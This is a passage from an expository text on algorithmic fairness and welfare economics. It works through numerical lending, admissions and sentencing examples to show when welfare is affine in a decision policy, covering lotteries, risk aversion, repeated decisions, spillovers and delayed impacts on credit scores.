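In another example from Kasy and Abebe, half of each of two equally large groups is productive, and the government pays an employer a subsidy for hiring members of the disadvantaged group. The employer hires everyone in that group and the productive half of the other. If the subsidy ends, it hires only the productive half of each. A job is worth 1 to everyone, but members of the advantaged group start 1 unit ahead. If the utility table counts only the job, ending the subsidy appears to close a gap of 0.5 between the groups' averages. If it also counts the head start, the disadvantaged group goes from 0.5 behind on average to 1 behind. Adding 1 to every entry in the advantaged group's table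 accounts for the head start.

Separate tables do not help with the four applicants, because all four could belong to the same group. The analyst could instead divide each situation further, for example by type of loan. With two types, the table would have eight shares and eight values, and it would be accurate again.

If everyone with the same type of loan has the same table, and the planner averages over whole groups, the reasoning behind Wilms and Heitz's threshold theorem still works within each type. The lender can swap approvals among people who want the same type of loan, so the best policy has one cut-off for each type in each group. However, this takes much more data, because ten types of loan would mean 40 situations, and a group of 100 applicants would average only 2.5 people in each.

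The most flexible option is to let the values depend on all of an applicant's features, as in the opening formula of Gupta and colleagues. Welfare is then still affine in the policy, so linear programming still works. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, shows that the same is true if the planner applies a concave function to each person's welfare before averaging. The planner can therefore care about inequality within groups without giving up these methods. (This doesn't extend to every measure of inequality. The variance, for example, is not affine in the policy.)

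The planner does lose Wilms and Heitz's result that a single cut-off per group is best, since it doesn't cover individual utilities. When the lender gave borrowers' welfare a weight of 0.1, the borrowers' table gave a cut-off of about 56%. If a repaid loan is worth only 2 to a borrower instead of 10, approval is worth $8p - 5$ instead of $16p - 5$, and that borrower's cut-off rises to about 79%. The lender should therefore approve someone with a 60% chance of repaying who needs the loan badly, and refuse someone in the same group with a 75% chance who does not. This is cherry-picking by Favier and Calders's definition, although here the lender has a good reason for it.

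An audit based on only the four counts also becomes much less informative. Suppose a repaid loan could be worth anything from 2 to 18 to a borrower, and the auditor doesn't know which borrowers value it most. Under the lender's original policy, group A's expected utility could then be anywhere from 0.50 to 7.70, and group B's from −0.50 to 4.30, so the auditor could no longer tell which group was better off.

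Kasy and Abebe describe what an auditor would need instead. The auditor estimates how much approval changes the welfare of people with given features, multiplies this by the change in their probability of approval, and averages the results. For the four applicants, moving both loans from the first pair to the second changes average welfare by

$$\frac{-10 - 10 + 2 + 2}{4} = -4,$$

whereas an audit based on the four shares and a fixed table would find no change. For measures such as the variance, the auditor first calculates how a small change in each person's welfare would affect the measure, and the result is only an approximation.

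An auditor could ask people how much approval would benefit them, but Rosenfeld and Xu warn that people who know their answers will affect the decision have a reason to exaggerate. Observing what happens to borrowers avoids this problem, but the auditor then needs to compare approved and refused applicants with the same features. Kasy points out that a deterministic rule provides no such comparisons, because it treats everyone with the same features the same way. A lender could generate the missing data by making some of its decisions by lottery.

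## What if people care about risk or about having had a chance?

Suppose two applicants would both repay a loan and need it equally badly, but the lender can make only one loan. It could pick the first applicant or toss a coin. Either way, one applicant gets a loan and repays it, and the other gets none. The four shares are the same in both cases, and the average utility by the borrowers' table is $(10 - 1)/2 = 4.50$, even though only the coin toss gives the second applicant a chance.

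A share of $p_{11} = 0.5$ can mean that half the group is certain to get a loan, or that everyone has a 50% chance of one. The formula gives both cases the same value because it averages over people and over chance in a single step. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the difference matters, in a dispute that began with Harsanyi.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin toss

Besides the veil of ignorance, Harsanyi had a second argument for adding up utilities, a theorem in his 1955 paper. It has three premises. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences satisfy them too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. As Coulhon and Mongin (1989) state the result, society's utility must then be an affine function of the individual utilities,

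$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

They add that Harsanyi's first proof was faulty, but later economists supplied rigorous ones. The basic idea is that, under expected utility, the value of a coin toss between two options is halfway between their values. If this is true for every individual and for society, and society's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities, then going halfway between two lists of individual utilities must also take society's utility halfway. Society's utility must therefore be an affine function of the individuals' utilities, because only affine functions have this property.

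The theorem implies equal weights $a_i$ only with a further assumption of impartiality. It is also about how social welfare depends on people's utilities, while the affine-utility assumption is about how a group's welfare depends on the four shares.

The controversial premise is that society's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which is part of expected utility theory. For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, and any probability $\alpha$ above zero,

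$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \;\succsim\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". In other words, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) takes as its starting point. A government has one indivisible good and two people, A and B, with equal claims to it, so it is indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B. Each option can be mixed 50-50 with giving the good to A. The first mixture gives A the good for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss between A and B. The independence axiom requires the government to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better.

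Diamond rejected applying the independence axiom to society. His objection does not challenge individual preferences, so A and B may each value a 50% chance of getting the good at exactly half the value of the good.

Epstein and Segal therefore replace that axiom with two others. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between mixing them one third to two thirds and mixing them two thirds to one third. And if at least one person strictly prefers each of the two lotteries, society must strictly prefer an equal mixture to either. Together with standard conditions, these axioms make social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, one such function is

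$$W = \lambda(u_A^2 + u_B^2) + 2u_A u_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

If the good is worth 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, giving it to A scores 0.50 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, total utility increasingly determines the ranking, and the coin toss loses its advantage.

### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that even if randomness had value, life already supplies enough of it. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal reply that their axiom calls for a lottery only when society is otherwise indifferent. If nature has already given people equal chances, society may no longer be indifferent, and another lottery could make things worse. They don't say which past luck counts, and a regulator who regarded birth as a fair lottery would have little reason to object to any gap between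 groups.

Another difficulty is that the argument for tossing a coin seems to apply again after the toss. If the coin picks A, the government once more has to choose between giving the good to A and tossing a coin, so it might go on tossing forever. Epstein and Segal answer that B has now had a fair chance, and that the government should take this into account.

Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, the first unit of money is worth 2, and the second adds 1. The planner wants to maximise the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. Suppose the first person wins the toss. If the planner now starts afresh and multiplies the two people's current utilities, keeping to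 the plan gives $12 \times 2 = 24$, while giving all the money to the loser gives $10 \times 3 = 30$. A planner who ignores the earlier chances will therefore break the original plan. Epstein and Segal avoid this by changing the weights after the toss, so that people who had better chances earlier count for less.

A third response keeps the independence axiom but treats losing a fair toss as a different outcome from being passed over without a chance. Suppose a repayer who loses a toss gets the usual −1, but one who never had a chance gets −5. The average utility is then $(10-5)/2 = 2.50$ if the lender picks one applicant and 4.50 if it tosses a coin, so even a planner who maximises total utility prefers the toss.

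This preserves Harsanyi's theorem but not the four-value table. Picking the first applicant and picking the second each give 2.50, so under the affine-utility assumption, tossing a coin between them should also give 2.50. It gives 4.50 because the value of a refusal now depends on the procedure, which violates the fourth condition behind the assumption.

The philosopher John Broome, who has also defended redescribing outcomes, developed an account of fairness in which the lottery is valuable even if nobody feels better for it. In his account, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, an equal chance is a substitute for an equal share. Fairness requires only equal treatment. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome writes that "fairness has been perfectly achieved" when all candidates receive the same amount, even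 if that amount is nothing.

On this view, a lender that refuses both applicants is perfectly fair to them, though wasteful. A planner who accepts the view can keep the utility table as a measure of welfare and weigh fairness separately. Cases where claims differ in strength are harder, because the lottery should then favour the stronger claim, and it's unclear by how much. For example, it isn't obvious that an applicant who is twice as likely to repay has twice as strong a claim to a loan.

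### One coin for everyone or one for each person

A lottery can also produce very unequal results, depending on how the lender runs it. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, all of whom would repay. The table below compares four policies. The realised gap is the difference between the groups' average utilities after any coin tosses.

| Policy | Group A's expected utility | Group B's expected utility | Realised gap | Loans made |
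|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all of group A and none of group B | 10.00 | −1.00 | 11.00 | 100 |
| Toss one coin to decide which group gets the loans | 4.50 | 4.50 | 11.00 | 100 |
| Toss one coin to decide whether everyone or nobody gets a loan | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 | 200 or 0 |
| Toss a separate coin for each applicant | 4.50 | 4.50 | about 0.62 on average | about 100 |

Under each of the three lotteries, every applicant has a 50% chance and each group has an expected utility of 4.50. The formula therefore gives all three the same value, although one always leaves a gap of 11 and another never leaves a gap. Epstein and Segal's quadratic function can't distinguish them either, because it also depends only on people's expected utilities.

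The same choice arises with the random mixtures of classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues' method produces. A lender could draw a new classifier for each applicant, or draw one at the start and use it for everyone. The expected rates are the same, but in the second case the lender may draw a classifier that violates the fairness constraint for as long as it is used.

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it rests on people's prospects before chance is resolved, and *ex post* if it rests on what they actually receive. The three lotteries are equally good ex ante but not ex post. In Diamond's example, giving the good to A and tossing a coin are equally good ex post, since both leave one person with the good and one without, but they are not equally good ex ante.

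The ex ante and ex post perspectives also conflict when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that a planner can accept both criteria under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty. Suppose an applicant thinks they have an 80% chance of repaying, while the lender's model estimates 20%. With the utilities in the borrowers' table, the loan would raise the applicant's expected utility by 7.8 under their own estimate and lower it by 1.8 under the model's. A planner has to decide whether to respect the applicant's view of their prospects or protect them from a likely default.

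### Weighing prospects and results together

One compromise is to give some weight to each perspective. Saito (2013) developed such a model for individuals in *Social Preferences under Risk*. In his opening story, a football fan finds one Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to go secretly or toss a coin with his brother for it. The toss gives them equal chances, but one of them will still miss the game.

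Saito writes the value of a lottery $p$ over payoffs $x$ as

$$V(p) = \delta\, U(E_p[x]) + (1-\delta)\, E_p[U(x)].$$

Here $U$ is the person's own payoff, minus one penalty for being behind others (envy) and another for being ahead (guilt). The first term applies $U$ to everyone's expected payoffs, so it measures equality of prospects. The second applies $U$ to each possible result and then averages, so it measures equality of results. The weight $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

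A planner could use the same form but let $U$ be the utility of the worse-off group. With $\delta = 0.5$, approving only group A scores −1.00, tossing one coin to choose between the groups scores 1.75, separate tosses score about 4.35, and a single coin for everyone scores 4.50. This planner can distinguish all four policies, unlike one who uses only expected utilities or only realised gaps. The order is still open to dispute, because the top-ranked policy gives nobody a loan half the time. A planner who wanted to avoid that would need to add a penalty for risks that everyone shares.

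Experiments suggest that many people care about prospects. Saito cites one by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, who let 60 people choose between receiving one euro, donating it to the Red Cross, and leaving the choice to an even lottery. A quarter chose the lottery. Someone who maximised expected utility would not strictly prefer it to both of the other options. In Saito's model, a person whose envy exceeds their guilt splits the chances equally only if

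$$\delta \ge \frac{1 + \text{envy} - \text{guilt}}{\text{envy} + \text{guilt}}.$$

With an envy of 1 and a guilt of 0.75 per unit of difference, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.71.

*Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) reports a more detailed experiment, in which randomly paired participants made dozens of choices affecting both people's payoffs. In one task, participants set the probabilities of two outcomes, one better for themselves and the other better for their partner. Between 50% and 60% consistently tried to make the chances fairer. Participants also cared about the results. They chose a safe option over a gamble more than 50% more often when one person's gain would be the other's loss than when both would win or lose together, even though their own risk was the same.

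Feldman and López Vargas also tested the prediction of Saito's model that people who care more about fair chances tolerate more risk. They found no evidence for it, so a single weight may be too simple. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) found that many participants considered only whether people had had the same opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution after the results were known.

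These experiments are reasonable evidence that people care about both chances and results. They are weaker evidence about which $\delta$ a regulator should use, since Saito's model and the experiments behind it mostly concern people who have a personal stake in the result.

### Where to apply the curve

When a planner applies a concave function such as the square root to utilities, the result depends on whether she applies it before or after averaging. Suppose half the utilities are 0 and half are 100. The square root of the mean is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, the same as if everyone had 50. The mean of the square roots is $(0+10)/2 = 5$, the same as if everyone had only 25.

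With people in groups, there are three places to apply the curve. Suppose a loan is worth 100 and a refusal 0, and two groups are equally large:

| Policy | Root of each person's result | Root of each person's expected utility | Root of each group's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a fixed half of each group | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| Give everyone a 50% chance | 5.00 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Approve all of group A and none of group B | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

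A planner who applies a concave function to each person's result is indifferent among all three policies. One who applies it to each person's expected utility agrees with Diamond and prefers the lottery. One who applies it to each group's expected utility objects only to the third policy, because only that policy treats the groups differently. All three planners can call themselves averse to inequality, so a regulator needs to ask whether they mean inequality in results, in individuals' expected utility, or in groups' expected utility.

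Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, also applies the curve to group averages, and points out that it matters whether one measures benefits or harms. For example, suppose one model makes no errors in group A but gets 40% of group B wrong, and another gets 25% of each group wrong. If the groups are equally large, the first model has the better average square root of accuracy (0.89 versus 0.87), but the second has the better average squared error rate (0.0625 versus 0.08). Both measures penalise inequality, but they disagree because one penalises low accuracy and the other penalises high error.

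Heidari and colleagues apply the curve to each person's result. In experiments on the COMPAS and crime data, they trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping the average utility of the people affected above a chosen minimum. Raising the minimum reduced accuracy, but consistently reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the gaps in errors between racial groups. Greater risk aversion made inequality fall faster and reduced accuracy more. On COMPAS, being male initially counted against a defendant, but with a high enough minimum it counted in his favour.

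Not every measure improved. On the crime data, the gap in average predictions between white-majority and other communities shrank at first, then quickly grew back to about its original size. The model reached a high minimum mainly by adding a constant to all its predictions, which makes everyone better off but doesn't narrow the differences between them.

The COMPAS results are also weaker evidence for risk aversion than they appear. Mistakes in a person's favour count as the largest benefit, so average utility is highest when the model gives everyone the favourable prediction, which leaves no gaps. Some of the narrowing probably comes from this reward for leniency, which would exist even if the utility function were not curved.

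More recent work replaces the square root with measures of risk from finance. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, study a planner who decides, for example, whom to admit to college. One of their measures is average value-at-risk, the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of people. Unlike with the square root, adding the same constant to everyone's welfare never changes which policy is best under this measure, so the planner doesn't need a meaningful zero point.

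Burgh and Melo used data on how living near a college affects education, and found that a risk-averse planner would assign places quite differently from one who maximised the average. The risk-averse planner would give more places to people with lower welfare, although the method gives no extra weight to any group. In data on a job training programme, however, risk aversion made no difference to the assignment.

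Their planner applies the risk measure to the average welfare of people with the same observed characteristics. Burgh and Melo prove that this never makes a policy look worse, and can make it look better, than applying the measure to what each person actually receives. Suppose there are two types of applicant, and half of each type end up with 0 and half with 100. The worst-off half has an average of 0 if the planner compares people, but 50 if the planner compares types, because averaging first hides the risk within each type.

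### The veil of ignorance against parity

Liang and Lu show that a concave function meant to express a concern for fairness often doesn't lead to the familiar parity criteria. In their example, a clinic decides whom to treat from two equally large groups of patients, knowing only which group each patient belongs to. Eighty percent of group 1 and 20% of group 0 need treatment. A correct decision is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. The planner averages the square roots of the groups' expected utilities.

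| Policy | Group 1's expected utility | Group 0's expected utility | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all of group 1 and none of group 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Treat a random half of each group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The planner chooses the first policy, and would with any increasing concave function in place of the square root. But that policy violates equalised odds as badly as possible, because everyone in group 1 who needs treatment gets it and nobody in group 0 does. To satisfy equalised odds, the clinic has to treat the same fraction of both groups, which always lowers the average utility from 0.80 to 0.50. Loosening the criterion makes no difference unless it allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

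Liang and Lu prove that the conflict is general. They consider rules that combine any measure of accuracy with statistical parity, equalised odds, or equal false positive or false negative rates. For each such rule and each planner behind the veil, there is some population for which the planner's choice differs from the rule's, provided that the decisions suit some people and not others.

The theorem doesn't show how common such populations are. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would be best for the planner and would also satisfy equalised odds. The proof relies on populations where group membership is the only information available, and a clinic that could examine its patients would face a milder conflict.

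The example also gives some support to equalised odds. A member of group 0 who needs treatment has no chance of getting it, and it is little comfort that the group does well on average. If only people who need treatment have a claim, the groups' expected utilities under the first policy are 1 and 0. Baumann and colleagues can derive parity from expected utilities because they let the planner leave some people out of the average and aim for equality. Liang and Lu find the two approaches incompatible because their planner, behind the veil of ignorance, counts everybody and wants to raise each group's utility. They conclude that parity criteria need a justification other than the veil, not that the criteria are mistaken.

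### Repeated decisions

People rarely face only one decision. Someone may apply to several lenders, or to the same lender every few years, and what matters to them is how they fare overall. Suppose a person applies twice, and their utility is the square root of the number of approvals. Two independent 50% chances leave them with no approvals a quarter of the time, one approval half the time and two approvals a quarter of the time, so their expected utility is

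$$\tfrac14\sqrt{0} + \tfrac12\sqrt{1} + \tfrac14\sqrt{2} \approx 0.85.$$

A guarantee of exactly one approval is worth 1. The approval rate is 50% in both cases, so a table that assigns a fixed value to each separate decision would give them the same value.

The difference grows if the decisions are connected. When both lenders use the same model, a person whom one of them refuses will also be turned down by the other. Suppose a person is equally likely to be someone the model approves or someone it refuses. They then get two approvals or none, and their expected utility falls to 0.71. With more applications, independent decisions and a shared model have very different effects:

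| Each decision has a 50% chance of approval | Two applications | Ten applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approval guaranteed for exactly half | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Independent decisions | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| The same decision every time | 0.71 | 1.58 |

When lenders decide independently, luck mostly evens out over repeated applications, so the loss compared with the guarantee falls from 15% for two applications to about 1% for ten. If the lenders share a model, the loss stays at 29% however many times the person applies. An auditor who examined each lender separately would see the same approval rate in every case.

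Treating a person's whole history as a single outcome repairs the formula. For two applications, the table would list 0 for no approvals, 1 for one and 1.41 for two, and welfare would again be a weighted sum. But the auditor would have to follow people from one lender to the next, and the table would grow quickly. With four possible situations for each decision, ten decisions produce over a million histories.

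Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, has the same problem. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) give each group or other interested party a running total of rewards, called its return. They combine the returns with a welfare function that gives more weight to whoever has less. As with the square root, the result depends on whether one averages before or after applying the function. They argue that a fair system should maximise the welfare of the expected returns, and that maximising the expected welfare of the actual returns cannot guarantee fairness.

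A small example shows what their choice leaves out. On each of two days, a system gives one unit of a good to one of two people. Welfare is a weighted sum of the two people's totals, with a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person's total and 1/3 on the other's. If the system tosses a coin each day, each person expects one unit, so the welfare of the expected returns is 1. It is also 1 if the two people take turns. But with coin tosses, one person gets both units half the time, so the expected welfare of the actual returns is 0.83, compared with 1 for taking turns.

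To take turns, the system needs a record of who received the first unit. Siddique and colleagues add a second network that tracks what everyone has received so far. They use it to adjust the probabilities of the trained system's actions, leaving the system itself unchanged. In their experiments, this substantially improved welfare while preserving the system's performance on its main task.

However, the goal they state doesn't require memory. Expected returns depend only on how often the system takes each action in each state at each step, so a system that ignores the past and randomises can achieve the same expected returns as one that remembers it. Memory does help to make the actual returns fair, but they rejected that goal. It seems to be the better goal for a system that will make only one series of decisions about the people concerned, because an unlucky person will have no later series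 in which to catch up.

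## What if welfare depends on more than a person's own decision and outcome?

A credential such as a selective degree is worth less to each holder the more people have one. Suppose it is worth 1 minus the share of people who hold it, and that everyone else gets 0. If a school awards it to a share $r$ of the population, average welfare is $r(1-r)$, which is 0.16 whether the share is 20% or 80%. If the school instead tosses a separate coin for each person to choose between these two policies, about half the population gets the credential, and average welfare is about 0.25. Under the affine-utility assumption, it would be the average of the two policies' welfare, which is 0.16.

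(If the school tossed one coin for everybody, the share would still be either 20% or 80%, and expected welfare would stay at 0.16.)

A utility table fails here because the value of the credential depends on the policy. An analyst who observed a share of 20% would enter 0.8 as the credential's value and predict an average welfare of 0.64 at a share of 80%, four times the true figure. Each new holder gains $1-r$, but existing holders lose a total of $r$, so once more than half of people hold the credential, each further award lowers average welfare.

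This also makes it impossible to audit one group at a time. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of an equally large group B hold the credential. The overall share is 35%, so the credential is worth 0.65, and average welfare is 0.325 in group A and 0.13 in group B. If the school raises group B's share to 50%, the credential is worth 0.50. Average welfare then rises to 0.25 in group B and falls to 0.25 in group A, although the school treats everyone in group A as before.

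An analyst can replace the table with a function of every group's shares, but then has to estimate how the value changes with the number of holders, which data from a single policy can't show. Finding the best policy can also become harder, because a series of small improvements may not lead to it. A school that kept making small improvements would reach the best policy in the credential example, because the curve has a single peak. But suppose a messaging service is worth $r$ to each user when a share $r$ of people have it, and costs 0.5 per user to provide. Average welfare is then $r^2 - 0.5r$, which is 0 if nobody has the service, negative for any share between 0 and one half, and 0.5 if everybody has it. A planner who started with a few users and looked only at small changes would shut the service down.

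Sometimes a person's welfare depends on who the other people are and not just how many, so no function of the shares can describe it. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, give the example of electoral districts, where how well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives in it.

### Diversity

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, contrast diabetes screening with college admissions. There are effectively enough diabetes tests for everyone, so they value a screening policy by adding up what screening is worth to each patient. College places are scarce, and an admissions committee may care about both the academic preparation of its students and the diversity of the class. People disagree about how to balance these aims.

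They prove that for committees that value both, common fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated. This means some other feasible policy is better no matter how much weight the committee gives to diversity. Here "almost always" has the technical meaning that exceptions are vanishingly rare among all possible populations.

A small example shows how a fairness criterion can fail on both counts. A college has 90 places. In the majority group, 50 applicants have an 80% chance of graduating if admitted, 40 have a 50% chance and 10 have none. In the minority group, 40 have a 90% chance and 60 have none.

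| Policy | Majority students | Minority students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most graduates | 50 | 40 | 76 |
| Most graduates with equal true positive rates | 60 | 30 | 72 |

The first policy admits every potential graduate in the minority group but only two thirds of those in the majority group, so it violates equality of opportunity. To equalise the rates at 75%, the college has to replace ten strong minority applicants with ten weaker majority applicants, which makes the class less diverse and less likely to graduate.

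The theorem doesn't quantify the losses. A policy counts as dominated even if the alternative would produce only a tiny fraction of one more graduate. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for better policies, but a college would have to calculate how much it could gain from them.

A committee can value diversity and still have a utility that is affine in the policy, for example if it adds a fixed bonus for each minority student it admits. Its utility is not affine if the bonus shrinks as the class becomes more mixed, so that the first minority student adds more than the fiftieth. The students' own utility is also not affine if they learn more in a mixed class, because the value of a place then depends on who else gets one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming no spillovers between people.

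### Preferences about parity itself

A planner may also care directly about how evenly a policy treats groups. In the United States, missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail, and some defendants miss theirs because they have no way to get there. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studies how a public defender's office could allocate free rides, using 22,283 cases from Santa Clara County, California. It assumes rides cost $5 a mile and everyone who gets one attends. If the office spent about $80,000 to get as many court appearances as possible, it would spend $7.40 per white client but only $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

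They therefore subtract a penalty from the expected utility of the policy:

$$U(\pi) = E[r] - \sum_g \lambda_g \,\lvert S_g - S\rvert,$$

where $r$ is the value of a decision and its outcome for one client, $S_g$ is average spending on group $g$, $S$ is average spending on everyone, and $\lambda_g$ says how much the planner minds a difference. Like the absolute gap between groups, the penalty is convex in the policy instead of affine.

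This replacement is fast to compute, because linear programming can handle absolute values. On random problems with 1,000 kinds of client, ten groups and five possible actions, the calculation took one or two seconds. A squared penalty is harder, and for arbitrary utilities the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. The hardness proof uses a planner who gets a utility of 1 if numbers attached to the chosen clients add up to exactly zero, and 0 otherwise, so near misses can't help guide a search.

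Nor does the penalty seem to require much more data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated how large a randomised trial would have to be to find a nearly optimal policy, and their upper bounds are the same with and without it. The trial has to reveal how rides affect attendance, whereas the office can work out its spending on each group from the policy itself. (These are only upper bounds, so the true requirements could still differ.)

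The penalty requires a value for $\lambda_g$. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers a series of comparisons and choosing the value that best fits their answers. They also surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Most respondents would give up some court appearances to provide more rides for Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. So a rule requiring equal numbers of rides would match the average answer but displease many respondents.

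Parity rules were sometimes efficient in this work. In a simulated population, requiring equal treatment rates and requiring equal false negative rates each gave a policy on the Pareto frontier, although a planner with other preferences would have chosen neither policy.

The survey measured what observers think of a disparity, so its results should affect how the planner compares groups but leave each group's expected utility unchanged. If Vietnamese clients themselves feel worse off because the office spends less on them, the disparity should also count in their welfare, and the planner would then have to avoid counting the same complaint twice.

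### When the decision changes the outcome

The loan example treats Y as a fact about the applicant that the lender cannot change. In other settings the decision affects the outcome. Let $D = 1$ mean that a judge spares a convicted person prison, and $Y = 1$ that the person does not reoffend. Each person now has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ if spared and $Y(0)$ if imprisoned. If the judge spares people with features $X$ with probability $\pi(X)$, then

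$$p_{11} = E[\pi(X)\,Y(1)], \qquad p_{01} = E[(1-\pi(X))\,Y(0)],$$

and the other two shares have the same form. All four are affine in the policy, so welfare is too, as long as each person's two potential outcomes are fixed.

The price is a second prediction. If a person would stay out of trouble with probability $q_1$ when spared and $q_0$ when imprisoned, the gain from sparing them is

$$v_{10} - v_{00} + (v_{11}-v_{10})\,q_1 - (v_{01}-v_{00})\,q_0.$$

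A single cut-off on one risk score can't capture this, because two people with the same $q_1$ may have very different values of $q_0$.

Equality of opportunity has a worse problem, since its claim differentiator is Y. Blandin and Kash describe "backlash" individuals, who reoffend only if they go to prison. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 would never reoffend, 20 would reoffend only if imprisoned, and 20 would reoffend in any case. The judge spares the first 80 people in group A from prison, but only the first 60 in group B. In both groups, everyone who doesn't reoffend was spared, so the true positive rate is 100%. Yet 20 people in group B reoffended because they were imprisoned. By imprisoning them, the judge removed them from the set of people with a claim, which Blandin and Kash call a self-fulfilling prophecy.

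The average over people with $Y = 1$ also stops being affine in the policy, because the number of such people now depends on the judge's decisions, just as the number of approved applicants in predictive parity depends on the lender's decisions.

People may also respond to the policy as a whole. Suppose an applicant will default unless they first put their finances in order, which lowers their utility by 4.5, and the lender refuses anyone who hasn't done so. If the lender approves everyone who has, the applicant's utility under the borrowers' table is $10 - 4.5 = 5.5$. If it approves nobody, the applicant makes no effort and gets 0. If it tosses a coin for each applicant who has made the effort, the expected utility of trying is $(10-1)/2 - 4.5 = 0$. So the coin toss gives the applicant 0 rather than 2.75, the midpoint of 5.5 and 0.

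For any fixed amount of effort, the applicant's expected utility is affine in the approval probability, which makes its graph a straight line. An applicant who chooses the best amount of effort gets the highest of these lines at each probability, so their expected utility is convex. If only the applicant's own effort matters, a lottery held after they choose is therefore never better for them than the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, and it can be much worse. If the lender tossed the coin publicly before they chose, the average would be 2.75 again.

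To predict such effects, the planner needs a model of behaviour instead of a table, and evidence from more than one policy to estimate that model. The attainable combinations of profit and welfare may also no longer form a convex set, so linear programming may miss the best policy.

### Linear in the policy, curved in the approval rate

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what lending does to borrowers' credit scores. In their model, a loan to someone with score $x$ changes that score by $\Delta(x)$ on average, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. If a share $s(x)$ of a group has score $x$ and the lender approves them with probability $\pi(x)$, the group's average score changes by

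$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x s(x)\,\pi(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

This is linear in the approval probabilities. But Liu and colleagues prove that if the lender uses a threshold rule and $\Delta(x)$ rises with the score, the change is a concave function of the approval rate. They call its graph the outcome curve.

Group B from the earlier examples shows how both can be true. It has 10 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 40 with a 52.5% chance and 50 with a 20% chance. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a score and a default subtracts 150.

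| Approval rate, best applicants first | Average change in group B's score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | +5.25 |
| 50% | −7.50 |
| 100% | −60.00 |

The curve bends because the lender approves the best applicants first, so later loans do less good and eventually do harm. Beyond an approval rate of about 26%, the group's average score is lower than if nobody had received a loan. Tossing a coin for each applicant also gives an approval rate of 50%, but the average change is −30, halfway between 0 for approving nobody and −60 for approving everybody. The threshold rule does better at the same rate because it approves the best applicants instead of a random half.

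A fairness criterion that forces the approval rate up can therefore lower the scores of the group it is meant to protect. Liu and colleagues show that this can happen under both statistical parity and equality of opportunity, and that neither criterion is always safer than the other. In their model, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as the chance of repayment at which the bank expects to profit is higher than the chance at which the borrower's score is expected to rise. That condition is plausible for a bank that risks the whole loan to earn the interest.

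They also simulated lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, statistical parity led it to lend so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. Equality of opportunity did not have this effect. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was more cautious and neither criterion lowered the average.

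Liu and colleagues propose that the bank instead choose the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. This approach depends on accurate estimates of $\Delta(x)$, and the figures of 75 and 150 points were assumptions. A credit score is also only a partial measure of welfare. Raising group B's approval rate from 10% to 50% lowers its average score, but it raises expected utility from 0.54 to 1.90 by the borrowers' table, which includes the value of what people can do with the money. Parity is also more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because the bank then lends the group too little.

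The model covers one round of lending. If people apply repeatedly and an earlier loan affects the value of a later one, welfare may not be affine in the approval probability.

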